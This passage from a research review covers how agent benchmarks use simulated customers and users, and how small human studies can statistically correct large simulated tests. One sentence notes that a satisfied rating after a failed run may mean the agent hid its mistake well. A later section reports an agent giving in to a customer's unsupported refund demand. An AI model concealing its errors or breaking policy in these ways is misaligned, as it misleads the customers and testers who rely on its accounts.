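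The researchers conclude that the automatic score doesn't capture what users care about. Some of the disagreement between the score and users clearly comes from flaws in the score. It doesn't distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal, and 81% of the conversations in which people said that policy had prevented success received a score of 1. Faulty labels in τ-bench cause some of the disagreement too.

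But people can also be wrong about whether the agent succeeded. Mei Patel, the simulated customer with the mistyped address, left satisfied although one of her orders still had the wrong house number. A real customer would find out when the parcel failed to arrive, but a study participant never would. A high rating after a failed run may mean that the label is wrong or that the agent hid its mistake well. Ratings and labels measure different things, so a tester who wants to know whether customers get good service needs both.

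A language model can't replace people in this survey. GPT-5.1, acting as a simulated customer, answered the same questions as people and rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than they did, on a scale from 0 to 2. It was also more willing to use the agent again, but slightly less likely to say that the task had succeeded.

### People without a real order

The people in both studies were also role-playing as customers. They followed a paragraph of instructions, had no order of their own, and lost nothing if the agent sent a parcel to the wrong house. This affects the comparison in more than one direction.

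In one task from *Lost in Simulation*, the participant plays a customer who has $1,131 left on a card and an order that costs more than $1,160. The participant must first ask to split the payment. If that is impossible, they must find the most expensive item and try to cancel only that. If that fails too, they must ask for the cheapest version of every item, and cancel the order if it still costs too much. The participant has to remember someone else's plan rather than decide what to do with their own money, as a real customer would, and the agent scores 0 if the participant skips a step.

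Such slips were common. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 28 of the failures with people and the agent alone for 11. With simulated users, the counts were 18 and 22. They see the human errors as the kind of ambiguity and misunderstanding that real customers bring. Some surely are, but others happen only because the participant is following a script. Because of the errors caused by the script, the lower success rate with people underestimates how well the agent would do with customers who know what they want.

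The larger study removed some of these slips. The researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role and answered the survey responsibly. In a check of 51 conversations, a person considered 40 sound. GPT-5 accepted 34 of those and rejected the other 6, and it also accepted 2 that the person did not consider sound. The filter makes the human data cleaner, but the participants who remain may be more careful than ordinary customers.

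Other differences could make real customers harder to serve. Someone who has lost money may be angrier and argue longer than a participant pretending to have lost it. Researchers on telephone systems noticed long ago that hired testers behave differently from real callers, and *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compares the two groups. Nobody has yet made such a comparison for τ-bench, so it is not known whether its simulated users are easier or harder to serve than real customers.

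Records of real shoppers avoid the problem of role-play, but they test how well a model predicts a particular person's actions. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026) uses 31,865 online shopping sessions. Prompted models reproduced the shopper's actual actions 11.86% of the time, and a small model trained on such records reached 17.26%. These figures are low, but predicting one person's next click is hard, and a simulator could get most individual clicks wrong and still produce a realistic mixture of customers.

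The limits of role-play also affect later work. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used the 495 conversations from the larger study as its model of how people behave in retail and airline tasks, and Kantharuban and Mueller used most of them to judge simulators. A simulator that matched these conversations perfectly would match mostly English-speaking Americans paid to act as customers.

### What the researchers would still use simulation for

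Neither team wants to abandon simulated users, but Seshadri and colleagues object to using them as the only evidence. They recommend testing with several simulating models, checking the results against people from different groups where possible, and stating the limits openly.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and for comparing many agents. People would then do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and the tester would report whether the agents rank in the same order as they did with simulated users. The tester could also use the human results to correct the simulated ones statistically. If several simulators agree, the result is less likely to depend on one model or prompt, but all of them could still be more patient than real people.

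This division of labour is sensible, though neither study tested its central assumption, that simulated users rank agents as real people would. Each used only one agent with people. When the larger study switched to an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reran five of the simulators but didn't collect new human conversations. The order of the simulators stayed largely the same, which is little evidence about the order of agents. If simulation raises every agent's score by 10 points, it still identifies the best one, but it may pick the wrong one if it raises scores more for agents that rarely ask questions than for those that ask often. Neither study ran the same agent with patient and impatient people, so it is unknown whether a robustness drop, such as 7 points with impatient simulated customers, would also occur with real ones.

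## Whether results carry over beyond the synthetic tasks

Even if a simulated customer behaved exactly like a person, most of the test would be artificial. Language models often write the requests, fill the database and decide which tasks to keep. Each step can introduce an artefact, a pattern that affects scores but doesn't occur in real use.

How much an artefact matters depends on what the tester wants to conclude. A shop may want to know how often an agent will succeed with its customers, which of two agents is better, or whether an agent has a particular weakness, such as giving in to customers who insist on a forbidden refund. If an artefact raises every agent's success rate by 10 percentage points, the estimated rates are too high but the ranking is still right. If it helps only some agents, the ranking may be wrong too, though a weakness the test exposed can still be real.

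### How artefacts arise

Synthetic requests often spell out too many of the steps, so the agent doesn't have to work them out. *EnvFactory* attributes this to trying to get more tasks through the checks, and compares the resulting requests to "instruction lists". For example, a simulated customer who has ordered a kettle might ask the agent to look up her account, confirm that the order is pending and then change its address, while a real customer would write "can you send the kettle to my new place?"

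*EnvFactory* tries to fix this problem by rewriting the conversations to replace order numbers with indirect references, leave out steps the agent could infer, and add some ambiguity and related goals. It compared three small models trained on 250 rewritten conversations with the same models trained on 250 unrewritten ones. Rewriting raised their scores on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark for tool calling, by 0.9, 0.4 and 1.0 points. With 800 test tasks, gains that small could easily be chance, so the paper's account of the problem is more convincing than its evidence that rewriting helps.

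Generated databases can lack the errors found in real ones. The task generator in *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) builds each starting database so that the agent's queries won't fail. A real shop has duplicate accounts and missing orders, and a test built this way can't show what an agent does when a lookup returns nothing.

In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence that the amount of irrelevant data in a database matters. They trained agents on databases that held only what each task needed, and on databases with varying amounts of irrelevant data. Given enough training tasks, the agents trained with the most irrelevant data did much better on new tasks. Finding the right record among many is evidently a separate skill, which a test hardly measures if its database holds only the records needed.

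Filters distort the mixture of tasks. The verifier agent of Keren and colleagues rejected about a quarter of the valid airline tasks and a sixth of the valid retail tasks, probably the harder ones. Suppose that half of all valid tasks are easy and half are hard, and that a verifier accepts 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. An agent that solves 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones has a true success rate of 65%, but on the accepted tasks it scores

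(0.95 × 90% + 0.55 × 40%) / (0.95 + 0.55) ≈ 72%.

Tuning task difficulty against particular models can also affect the ranking. Keren and colleagues extended their method to AppWorld, a benchmark that has no simulated user and in which agents write code to operate everyday apps. GPT-5.4 wrote 50 tasks, and the researchers then made them harder, using Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target models. Each agent attempted each task once.

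| Agent | 24 original tasks | 50 synthetic tasks | The same 50, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

The two target models lost 30 and 34 points, and the other two lost 24 and 30. This fits the idea that hardening most hurts the models it targets, but 50 tasks are too few to establish that.

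The results for DeepSeek 3.1 are more worrying. It solved fewer than half as many of the original tasks as Claude, but the two scored almost the same on the synthetic tasks. Making the synthetic tasks harder lowered both scores but still left them only 2 points apart, so added difficulty evidently doesn't guarantee that synthetic tasks distinguish between agents as the original tasks do.

An agent can adapt too closely to the simulated user it trains with. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small chat assistant with different simulated users, and language models scored the conversations from 0 to 100. One simulator was a language model given an ordinary prompt to play a user. Training with it raised the assistant's score by 20 points in tests with that same simulator, but by only 12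 points with an unfamiliar simulator built from real users' messages. Part of the gain therefore apparently depended on the simulator used in training.

### A ranking that changes with the customer

Changing the simulated user can change how agents rank, even when the tasks and scoring stay the same. Keren and colleagues ran five agents on their 50 airline tasks with each of two models simulating the customer.

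| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as customer | GPT-5.2 as customer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 34% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 36% |
| Qwen-32B | 13% | 10% |

GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Flash by 15 points with one customer and trails it by 22 with the other, dropping from first place to fourth. A company choosing between these two agents would pick a different one depending on which customer the tester used.

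Fifty tasks leave a lot of room for chance, however. If one treats the two success rates as independent, the standard error of the 15-point lead is at most about

√((0.49 × 0.51 + 0.34 × 0.66) / 50) ≈ 0.097,

which gives a 95% margin of 19 points either way. The lead could therefore be chance, while the 22-point deficit probably isn't. Together they make a swing of 37 points, with a margin of about 27. Because both agents did the same tasks, and did each several times, the true margins are probably narrower.

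However, this swing is the largest of 30 possible comparisons (ten pairs of agents in three domains), and the largest of many differences tends to overstate the real effect. GPT-5.2 stayed ahead of Gemini 3 Flash in retail and behind it in telecom, whichever model played the customer. The simulated user probably did change the airline ranking, but a rerun on new tasks would be stronger evidence than the results on these 50 tasks.

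The reversal doesn't look like favouritism, since both agents did worse with a customer played by their own model. In *EIBench*, however, each of two simulators gave its own model a higher score. The simulated user's anger and trust determine the grade there, so a simulator's preference can affect the score directly. Checking the final state instead prevents that direct effect, but some agents may still find it easier than others to talk to a user played by a particular model.

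*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same kind, checked for one form of this bias before choosing its simulator. It counted the errors each candidate model made as the simulated customer with three different agents. The chosen model, GLM-5.2, made the fewest errors with every agent, and it made no fewer when the agent was also GLM-5.2 than with the other agents.

Agents can also keep their ranking when their scores change a lot. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports results for four agents on *τ²-Bench* with three simulated users. One agent's retail score rose from 57.0% to 80.7% when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4 as the customer, and all four agents scored highest with Sonnet 5 in every domain. But their order in telecom stayed the same. In retail, the same agent came first with all three customers, though its lead with Sonnet 5 was only 0.2 points. Agents with very different scores will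 probably keep their order when the customer changes, but ranking agents with similar scores requires several simulated users and many more tasks.

### How well rankings agree

Levi and Kadar offer the best-known evidence that generated tasks can rank agents the same way hand-written tasks do. Their system, IntellAgent, uses a language model to split a company's policy document into separate rules, rate the difficulty of each, and estimate how likely any two are to come up in the same conversation. It then takes a random walk through the rules to choose a set with the desired total difficulty, and the model writes a request and a database to match those rules.

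GPT-4o played the customer and reviewed the finished conversations. The simulated customer had access to the agent's expected behavior at each step and could end the conversation as soon as the agent broke a rule.

IntellAgent generated 1,000 tasks for each of τ-bench's two domains, airline and retail, and tested six models, one larger and one smaller from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Pearson correlation between the models' success rates on IntellAgent and on τ-bench was 0.98 for airline and 0.92 for retail, where 1 would mean that the two sets of rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

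Six models are few for such a claim. The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation r from n models is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For the retail correlation, this gives a 95% interval from about 0.43 to 0.99. The choice of models also helps, because almost any sensible test would separate the larger ones from the smaller.

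Although the scores on the two benchmarks correlate, they also differ in ways that would matter to a buyer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 69% to 51% on τ-bench's retail tasks, but by only 71% to 68% on IntellAgent's. On average, the six models scored 25 points higher on IntellAgent's airline tasks than on τ-bench's, and 13 points higher in retail.

Answer keys can be wrong even when the correlation is high, because faults that lower every agent's score by a similar amount don't reduce the correlation. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, generated 975 tasks with IntellAgent, using five models for the early stages. In some of the airline tasks that a language model judge had rated poorly, they found that the description of correct behaviour included made-up steps or forbidden actions, left out a required confirmation, or gave the wrong compensation.

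Both tests also use the same shop and airline, with the same tools and policies, and both rely on simulated customers. Their agreement therefore shows that the generated tasks resemble the hand-written ones, but it is little evidence of how agents would perform in real service.

Zhou and colleagues compared simulators' rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' satisfaction. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of agents in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine agents make 36 pairs, and guessing would order about 18 of them correctly. The best simulator on this measure ordered 30 correctly (τ = 0.67). A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 had the best overall score in their evaluation but ordered only 26 correctly (τ = 0.44).

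*EIBench* reports somewhat closer agreement between simulated results and human judgments for its emotional customers. Annotators talked to two anonymous models in the same scenario and chose the one that handled it better. The rank correlation between their choices and the simulated results was 0.82 with one simulator and 0.70 with the other. The two simulators agreed better with each other (0.93, leaving out the models they were built on) than either did with people, so agreement between simulators is likely to overstate agreement with people.

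In both comparisons, the simulated ranking was much better than guessing but still got some pairs wrong. However, both rankings reflect people's preferences, not whether tasks were completed, and when people played the customer in τ-bench, their satisfaction predicted the automatic score poorly.

### What a single failure can establish

A success rate is an average over the test's tasks and customers, so it carries over only if their mix resembles the real one. But one genuine example is enough to show that a weakness exists, whatever the mix.

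In a simulated banking task from *SENTINEL*, a customer miscalculates their cash back and demands the difference from the bank, and the agent gives in and opens a dispute that the records don't support. To train the agent, *SENTINEL* then generates new customers who demand other things they can't have. A tester could do the same to find out whether the failure recurs. If the agent still gives in when the customer, the records, the wording and the simulator have all changed, the failure can't be due to a peculiarity of the original task. A person would have to check the policy to confirm that the agent should have refused.

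The tester may well have picked the most alarming of thousands of runs. That would bias an average, but the reruns are new data, so the choice doesn't bias their results.

Levi and Kadar found that all the models they examined had trouble with rules that require the user's consent. τ-bench can't detect this weakness because it scores only the final state and the information given to the user. The finding is worth following up even if the measured success rates are far from those in a real shop.

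One limit of this reasoning is that an agent may fail only in circumstances that a generator invented, such as a customer asking for the same product list three times. The weakness is real, but it may never affect anyone.

Finding no failure also proves much less than finding one. If an agent makes a certain mistake in 5% of relevant conversations, the chance of missing it in 20 independent runs is

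0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%, and those runs say nothing about kinds of customer the simulator never plays.

### Training on synthetic tasks

Many researchers argue for their synthetic tasks by showing that agents trained on them improve on other tasks. Szot and colleagues ran the largest such experiment. Their generator, SynthAPI, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write 64 apps with more than 10,000 tools, along with 458,752 tasks, each with a program that checks the result. They then trained three Qwen3.5 models on GLM-5.2's successful runs of these tasks. The table shows the models' success rates before and after training on the full data.

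| Test | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (harder split) | 14.7% → 66.4% | 26.4% → 77.0% | 61.5% → 81.5% |
| ASTRA-Bench | 57.4% → 74.2% | 71.8% → 76.8% | 80.2% → 82.3% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 27.3% → 51.1% | 39.3% → 53.6% | 54.4% → 65.0% |
| New SynthAPI apps | 0.3% → 53.0% | 1.5% → 64.0% | 20.0% → 69.8% |

The first three tests use apps and tools that SynthAPI didn't create, so the models had clearly learned something general. But none of SynthAPI's tasks involve customers, and Szot and colleagues deliberately chose tests where dealing with customers isn't the main difficulty.

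Even results this good are only indirect evidence that the tasks would make a valid test, because tasks can teach a skill without measuring how much of it an agent has. In the last row, for example, the two smaller models both scored almost zero on the new SynthAPI apps before training, even though their AppWorld scores differed by 12 points.

Szot and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a smaller selection of 32,768 tasks. Training on the full data instead raised its AppWorld score from 45.0% to 66.4%, while its score on the new SynthAPI apps fell from 56% to 53%. A developer with only the synthetic test would have concluded that the extra training had not helped.

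A simulated user may similarly be good for training agents but poor for testing them. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that agents performed better after practising with a specially trained 9-billion-parameter simulator than after practising with GPT-5.5. The improvement held with all nine user models in the test, none of which had been used in training. But when Zhou and colleagues compared six simulators, this one scored lowest on the measure based on real users' satisfaction with nine agents. However, they were comparing it with simulators of their own.

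Transfer is also uneven. Training with *EnvFactory* raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench* from 32% to 44%, but lowered its telecom score from 22% to 13%. Telecom scores also fell for the two smaller models, though only slightly for one of them. *BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a more extreme case, Simulator-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that others had trained for tool use. It scored 38.5% on *τ²-Bench*, compared with 30.0% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B, but only 5.3% on BFCL, where Qwen3-8B scored 41.9%.

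Few researchers have tested the trained agents with people. Suh and colleagues had 283 participants write a blog post, story or personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the prompted simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. This assistant had kept a 12-point gain with an unfamiliar simulator, but the gain did not carry over to people. Participants preferred the assistant trained with a simulator built from real users' messages 58.1% of the time.

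These were writing tasks without tools. In an automatic evaluation, the two trained assistants differed most on creative writing and did not differ significantly on mathematics and programming, where answers are mostly right or wrong. Correcting a delivery address is more like mathematics and programming in this respect, so the choice of simulator may matter less for such tasks. In live conversations with people, the agent trained with searched personas did somewhat better than the agent it was compared with, but the difference was within the likely margin of error.

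### Randomising what should not matter

Engineers who train robots in simulation face the same problem, because no simulator reproduces the friction of a real table exactly. A common remedy, domain randomisation, is to vary friction, weight and other conditions widely during training, so that the real values fall within the range. The robot then has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range.

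The equivalent for a shop is to vary everything that shouldn't change the correct outcome, such as names, the number of irrelevant orders and the order in which facts come up. Szot and colleagues' results support varying databases and tools. With up to about 500 training tasks, concentrating them in eight apps worked best, but with about 4,000 or more, using 64 apps was clearly better. At that scale, agents also learned more from seeing each request with four different databases than from seeing additional requests.

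Human behaviour is much harder to randomise than friction, which is a single number with a plausible range, because nobody has a complete list of the ways in which customers differ. A tester can draw personas at random, but if one language model plays them all, they share its habits. An impatient customer and a confused one may both write tidy sentences and answer exactly what the agent asked. Adding more personas doesn't make the test cover real behaviour that the model never produces.

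Suh and colleagues' experiment supports this. When tested with the unfamiliar simulator built from real messages, the assistant trained with a plain prompted user scored 73.0, the one trained with randomly drawn personas scored 76.8, and the one trained with a simulator based on human data scored 82.8. Using a larger, more capable model to play the personas did not significantly improve results.

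Prompted simulators can also follow their personas too closely. Tennenholtz and colleagues found that they matched their assigned persona more closely than real people matched theirs, and the result held with a second language model judge. A random mixture of such personas would contain many consistently impatient customers and few who are impatient for one message and then apologise.

Some traits, such as scepticism, may change what the customer wants as well as how she talks, and friction has no comparable effect. People also respond to how the agent treats them, so a tester can't fix their behaviour in advance.

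Even simulating every kind of real customer wouldn't give the right success rate, because that also depends on how common each kind is. Wide variation is useful for training agents and finding weaknesses, but the real proportions have to come from data on real people.

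## Correcting a large synthetic test with a small human one

A shop that knows how often each kind of customer occurs can turn its simulated results into one expected success rate. If behaviour b occurs in a share w_b of real sessions, and the agent succeeds in a share s_b of simulated runs with it, the expected rate is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …,

where the shares w add up to 1. As the example of very hostile customers showed, a rare behaviour hardly changes this average. If the agent succeeds with 80% of ordinary customers, and a behaviour that occurs in 5% of sessions halves this to 40%, the average is still 78%. But the agent fails these customers three times as often as the others, and they account for 3 of every 22 failures. The shop therefore needs the rate for each behaviour as well as the average.

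Rare behaviours also need a larger share of the test runs than they have of real sessions. If a tester divides 1,000 runs in the real proportions, only 50 include the rare behaviour, and the margin of error on its 40% result is about 14 points. If 300 of the 1,000 runs include it, the margin falls to less than 6 points. The tester can still weight the results by the real proportions, and the margin on the overall average grows only from 2.5 to 2.8 points.

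The weights can decide which agent looks better. A second agent that succeeds with 76% of ordinary customers and 70% of difficult ones has a lower average than the first if difficult customers make up less than about 12% of sessions, and a higher average if they make up more. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which replays developers' recorded sessions with new coding agents, reports that the ranking of models differed with users' habits, such as whether they gave details at the start.

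### Frequencies from real coding sessions

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) took such frequencies from 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. A language model labelled whether users' messages described the problem clearly or vaguely, and whether they suggested no cause, the right cause or a mistaken one. The paper also split mistaken users by how stubbornly they held their view, which gave eight personas. In the 13,530 sessions that changed any code, 53% of users opened with a clear description and no cause, 23% with a vague description and no cause, and 19% with a clear description and the right cause.

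Users also changed style from one message to the next, so Wu and colleagues measured those changes. For each test task, they drew a sequence of personas at the measured frequencies and fixed it before running any agent, so every agent was tested with the same simulated user. A prepared list of facts limits what the simulated user can reveal, and software tests check the agent's code after every turn.

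The benchmark has 72 bug-fixing tasks, each with a limit of K turns. K is 5 for most tasks and 8 for the 22 that hide a second bug until the agent has fixed the first. An agent that solves a task in k turns scores (K + 1 − k)/K, so success on the third of five turns scores 0.6. A turn in which the agent doesn't edit the code counts as half a turn, and an unsolved task scores 0. The table shows the five best of the 11 agents.

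| Agent | Solved in 1 turn | Solved in up to 8 turns | Average score | Score, clear openings | Score, vague openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 80.6% | 0.640 | 0.671 | 0.540 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 76.4% | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.388 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 80.6% | 0.569 | 0.599 | 0.474 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 81.9% | 0.561 | 0.603 | 0.423 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 18.1% | 76.4% | 0.537 | 0.516 | 0.604 |

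Fable solved the most tasks in one turn, and GPT-6-Astra had solved the most by the eighth turn. Opus had the best score because it needed fewer turns. Many of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-6-Astra finished only one task ahead of Opus, and paired tests on the scores distinguished only 17 of the 55 pairs of agents.

Vague openings make up 24% of the tasks, close to their share of real sessions. Reweighting the last two columns as if half of all users opened vaguely would lift DeepSeek from fifth place to second and drop Fable from second to fourth. This shows how sensitive the ranking is to the weights, but it isn't a forecast, because the clear and vague openings come from different tasks and only 17 tasks have vague ones.

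Wu and colleagues also ran four agents on the same 50 single-bug tasks with a user who was always clear and right about the cause. Only 0.7% of the real sessions contain five such turns in a row. When the realistic user replaced this one, the score fell from 0.688 to 0.668 for Opus, from 0.656 to 0.580 for GPT-6-Astra and from 0.628 to 0.562 for DeepSeek, but rose from 0.428 to 0.470 for Kimi-K3. The agents' ranking stayed the same, but Opus's lead over GPT-6-Astra nearly tripled.

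The frequencies also have weaknesses. Wu and colleagues read ten sessions in each category and agreed with the model's label every time, but ten out of ten is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. They excluded the sessions in which no code changed, a third of the total, and some of those users may have given up. The later messages partly reflect how one assistant behaved, the same problem Tennenholtz and colleagues found in simulators trained on old conversations.

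Correct weights also don't make each simulated user realistic. If simulated vague users are more patient than real ones, the weighted average will still be too high, and only sessions with people can show by how much.

### The correction

Suppose a shop has 500 tasks and has run all of them with simulated customers. It can afford 100 sessions with people, so it draws 100 of the tasks at random and has one person do each, with the same agent. It can then estimate the agent's success rate with people on all 500 tasks as

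H + λ(S_all − S_sub).

Here H is the success rate with people on the 100 tasks, S_sub is the success rate with simulated customers on the same 100 tasks, and S_all is the success rate with simulated customers on all 500. The coefficient λ controls how much the simulated results count.

If H is 62%, S_sub is 74%, S_all is 78% and λ is 0.7, the estimate is

62% + 0.7 × (78% − 74%) = 64.8%.

With simulated customers, the agent scored 4 points lower on the 100 tasks also given to people than on the whole set, so those tasks were probably slightly harder than average. The correction raises the result of the human test to allow for this.

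The simulated customers made the agent look 12 points better than people did, but this doesn't bias the estimate. If simulation adds 12 points on every task, it adds 12 to both S_all and S_sub, and the difference between them stays the same. The estimate is also unbiased if the gap varies from task to task, because S_sub equals S_all on average over many random draws of 100 tasks. The term in brackets then averages zero for any fixed λ, so the estimate has the same average as H, which is the true success rate with people.

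This argument depends on the shop choosing the human-tested tasks at random. If the shop gave people only the short tasks, S_sub would differ systematically from S_all, and the correction would be right only if simulated results predicted human ones equally well on short and long tasks.

### How many human sessions it saves

The human result H is already unbiased without any correction, so the simulated runs can only make it more precise. Let σ_H² be the variance of the human results across tasks, σ_S² the variance of the simulated results, and c their covariance. With n human sessions and a very large number of simulated tasks, the variance of the estimate is

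(σ_H² − 2λc + λ²σ_S²) / n.

This is smallest when λ = c/σ_S². Substituting that value gives

(1 − ρ²) × σ_H² / n,

where ρ = c/(σ_H σ_S) is the correlation between human and simulated results on the same tasks. Since σ_H²/n is the variance with human sessions alone, a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of it, and 64 human sessions are then as informative as 100 without simulation. A correlation of 0.2 saves only about 4 sessions in 100. To halve the number of sessions, the correlation has to be about 0.71, as *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) calculates for automatic scores of text.

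The saving is smaller when the number of simulated tasks is limited. If people do n of the N tasks, ρ² in the formula becomes ρ²(1 − n/N). In the shop's test, where people do 100 of the 500 tasks, a correlation of 0.6 saves 29% instead of 36%, and the margin of error shrinks from 9.5 points to 8.0.

A badly chosen λ can make the estimate worse than using no simulation. If human and simulated results vary equally and the tester sets λ to 1, the variance is 2(1 − ρ) times the human-only variance, where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated results. This factor is 0.8 when ρ is 0.6, but 1.6 when ρ is 0.2.

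Even a perfect simulator may not reach a correlation of 0.6 with the results of single human sessions, because each result depends partly on chance. Suppose the agent's true success rates with people are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across tasks, and the simulator predicts each rate exactly. The variance of the true rates is then 1/12 and the variance of single human results is 1/4, so ρ² is 1/3 and ρ is about 0.58. The maximum correlation is higher if the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails the rest.

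Repeating the simulated runs brings the correlation closer to its ceiling, because averaging removes chance differences between runs. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) recommends such averaging when language models stand in for people in experiments. If a single simulated run has a correlation of 0.4 with the human result and 0.5 with another simulated run, the average of five runs has a correlation of

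0.4 × √(5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.52

with the human result. The saving rises from 16% to 27% without any more human sessions.

### Where the formula comes from and who uses it

Survey statisticians have long used the version with λ = 1, which they call the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regressions and other quantities, using predictions from any machine-learning system. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the adjustable λ, which makes the method at least as precise as human data alone when samples are large. People who run numerical simulations call the same idea control variates.

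Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, used it to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. The best ready-made models reduced the number of human judgments needed by about 12%, and a model they had trained further on human preferences reduced it by 25%. Those reductions correspond to correlations of roughly 0.35 and 0.5. They estimated λ from the same human judgments they used for the result. In theory this adds a small bias, but they found it negligible.

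In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) applied the method to 568 conversations between users and AI assistants, some of them unsafe. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, called 65.5% of the conversations risky, while experts called 52.5% risky, and its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59. Combining the judge's verdicts with 100 expert labels gave an estimate as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels would give alone. The formula predicts about 140 for a simple random sample. The best result came from sampling each subject area separately.

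A shop shouldn't expect savings this large. The judge and the expert read the same conversation, whereas a simulated customer and a person have two different conversations with the agent, and chance affects both. A closer parallel is *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which uses the method to correct the answers of simulated survey respondents.

The data for trying this correction on agents already exist, because *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had people and simulators do the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The number to calculate is the correlation between human and simulated outcomes across tasks, not the difference in average success. A simulator can be very useful even if it overstates success by 15 points everywhere, but one that gets the average exactly right is useless if its failures occur on different tasks from the human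 ones. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore measure the success rate and the match between individual outcomes separately.

### What the correction cannot repair

An unbiased average can hide errors for particular groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, the simulated success rate was nearly right for speakers of Standard American English but too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If the shop recruited only Standard American English speakers, its correction would be close to zero, and its estimate for African American Vernacular English speakers would stay more than 10 points too high.

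In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested how well a correction works for groups outside the human sample. Six language models simulated people in 12 countries answering 60 survey questions. Zerhoudi measured the average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the simulated answers for the other five. This reduced the error in those five from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9, leaving two thirds of it. Adding more simulators wouldn't have replaced the missing people, since all six models shared 58% of the error variance. The study used survey answers, and the correction may work differently for conversations with an agent.

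To fix this, the shop can apply the formula to each group separately and then combine the results with the weights w. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 human labels per group as a rule of thumb, so six kinds of customer would need at least 300 human sessions. If a behaviour appears in only 5% of sessions, the shop would have to sample about 1,000 people at random to get 50 who show it. It would do better to recruit such people deliberately, if it can identify them beforehand.

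The correction doesn't remove errors caused by wrong labels, because the same label scores both the person's session and the simulated one. Wrong labels can even make the correction look better than it is. Suppose the agent succeeds on 70% of correctly labeled tasks with either kind of customer, and the results have a correlation of only 0.2. If 10% of all tasks have labels that no agent can match, the agent always fails those tasks with both kinds of customer, and the correlation across all tasks rises to 0.35. The apparent saving rises from 4% to 12%, but the correction is estimating the wrong success rate more precisely.

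A new agent needs new human sessions, because simulation may raise some agents' scores more than others'. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee studied the equivalent problem for language model judges in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), using partly artificial data on four agents. When they measured the judge's error rates once and reused them for every agent, the corrected success rates were off by up to 24.5 points and never gave the true ranking in 250 repetitions. When people instead checked a random sample of each agent's runs, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

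A shop that tests a new version without new human sessions can reuse the old correction only by assuming that the gap between simulated and human sessions hasn't changed. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* argues more generally that experiments on simulated people rely on assumptions for the correctness that experiments on people get from their design.

The customers can change too, for instance when a shop that tested its agent in summer gets a rush of gift buyers in December. According to Merad and colleagues, this kind of mismatch, usually between old human labels and newer data, is the most common way users violate the method's assumptions. Regular human sessions can reveal the change, but checking an ordinary 95% interval after every session raises too many false alarms. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, such intervals contained the true rate at every check in only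 53.5% of cases. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but they are wider, and their guarantee holds only if the agent and the mix of tasks stay the same throughout.
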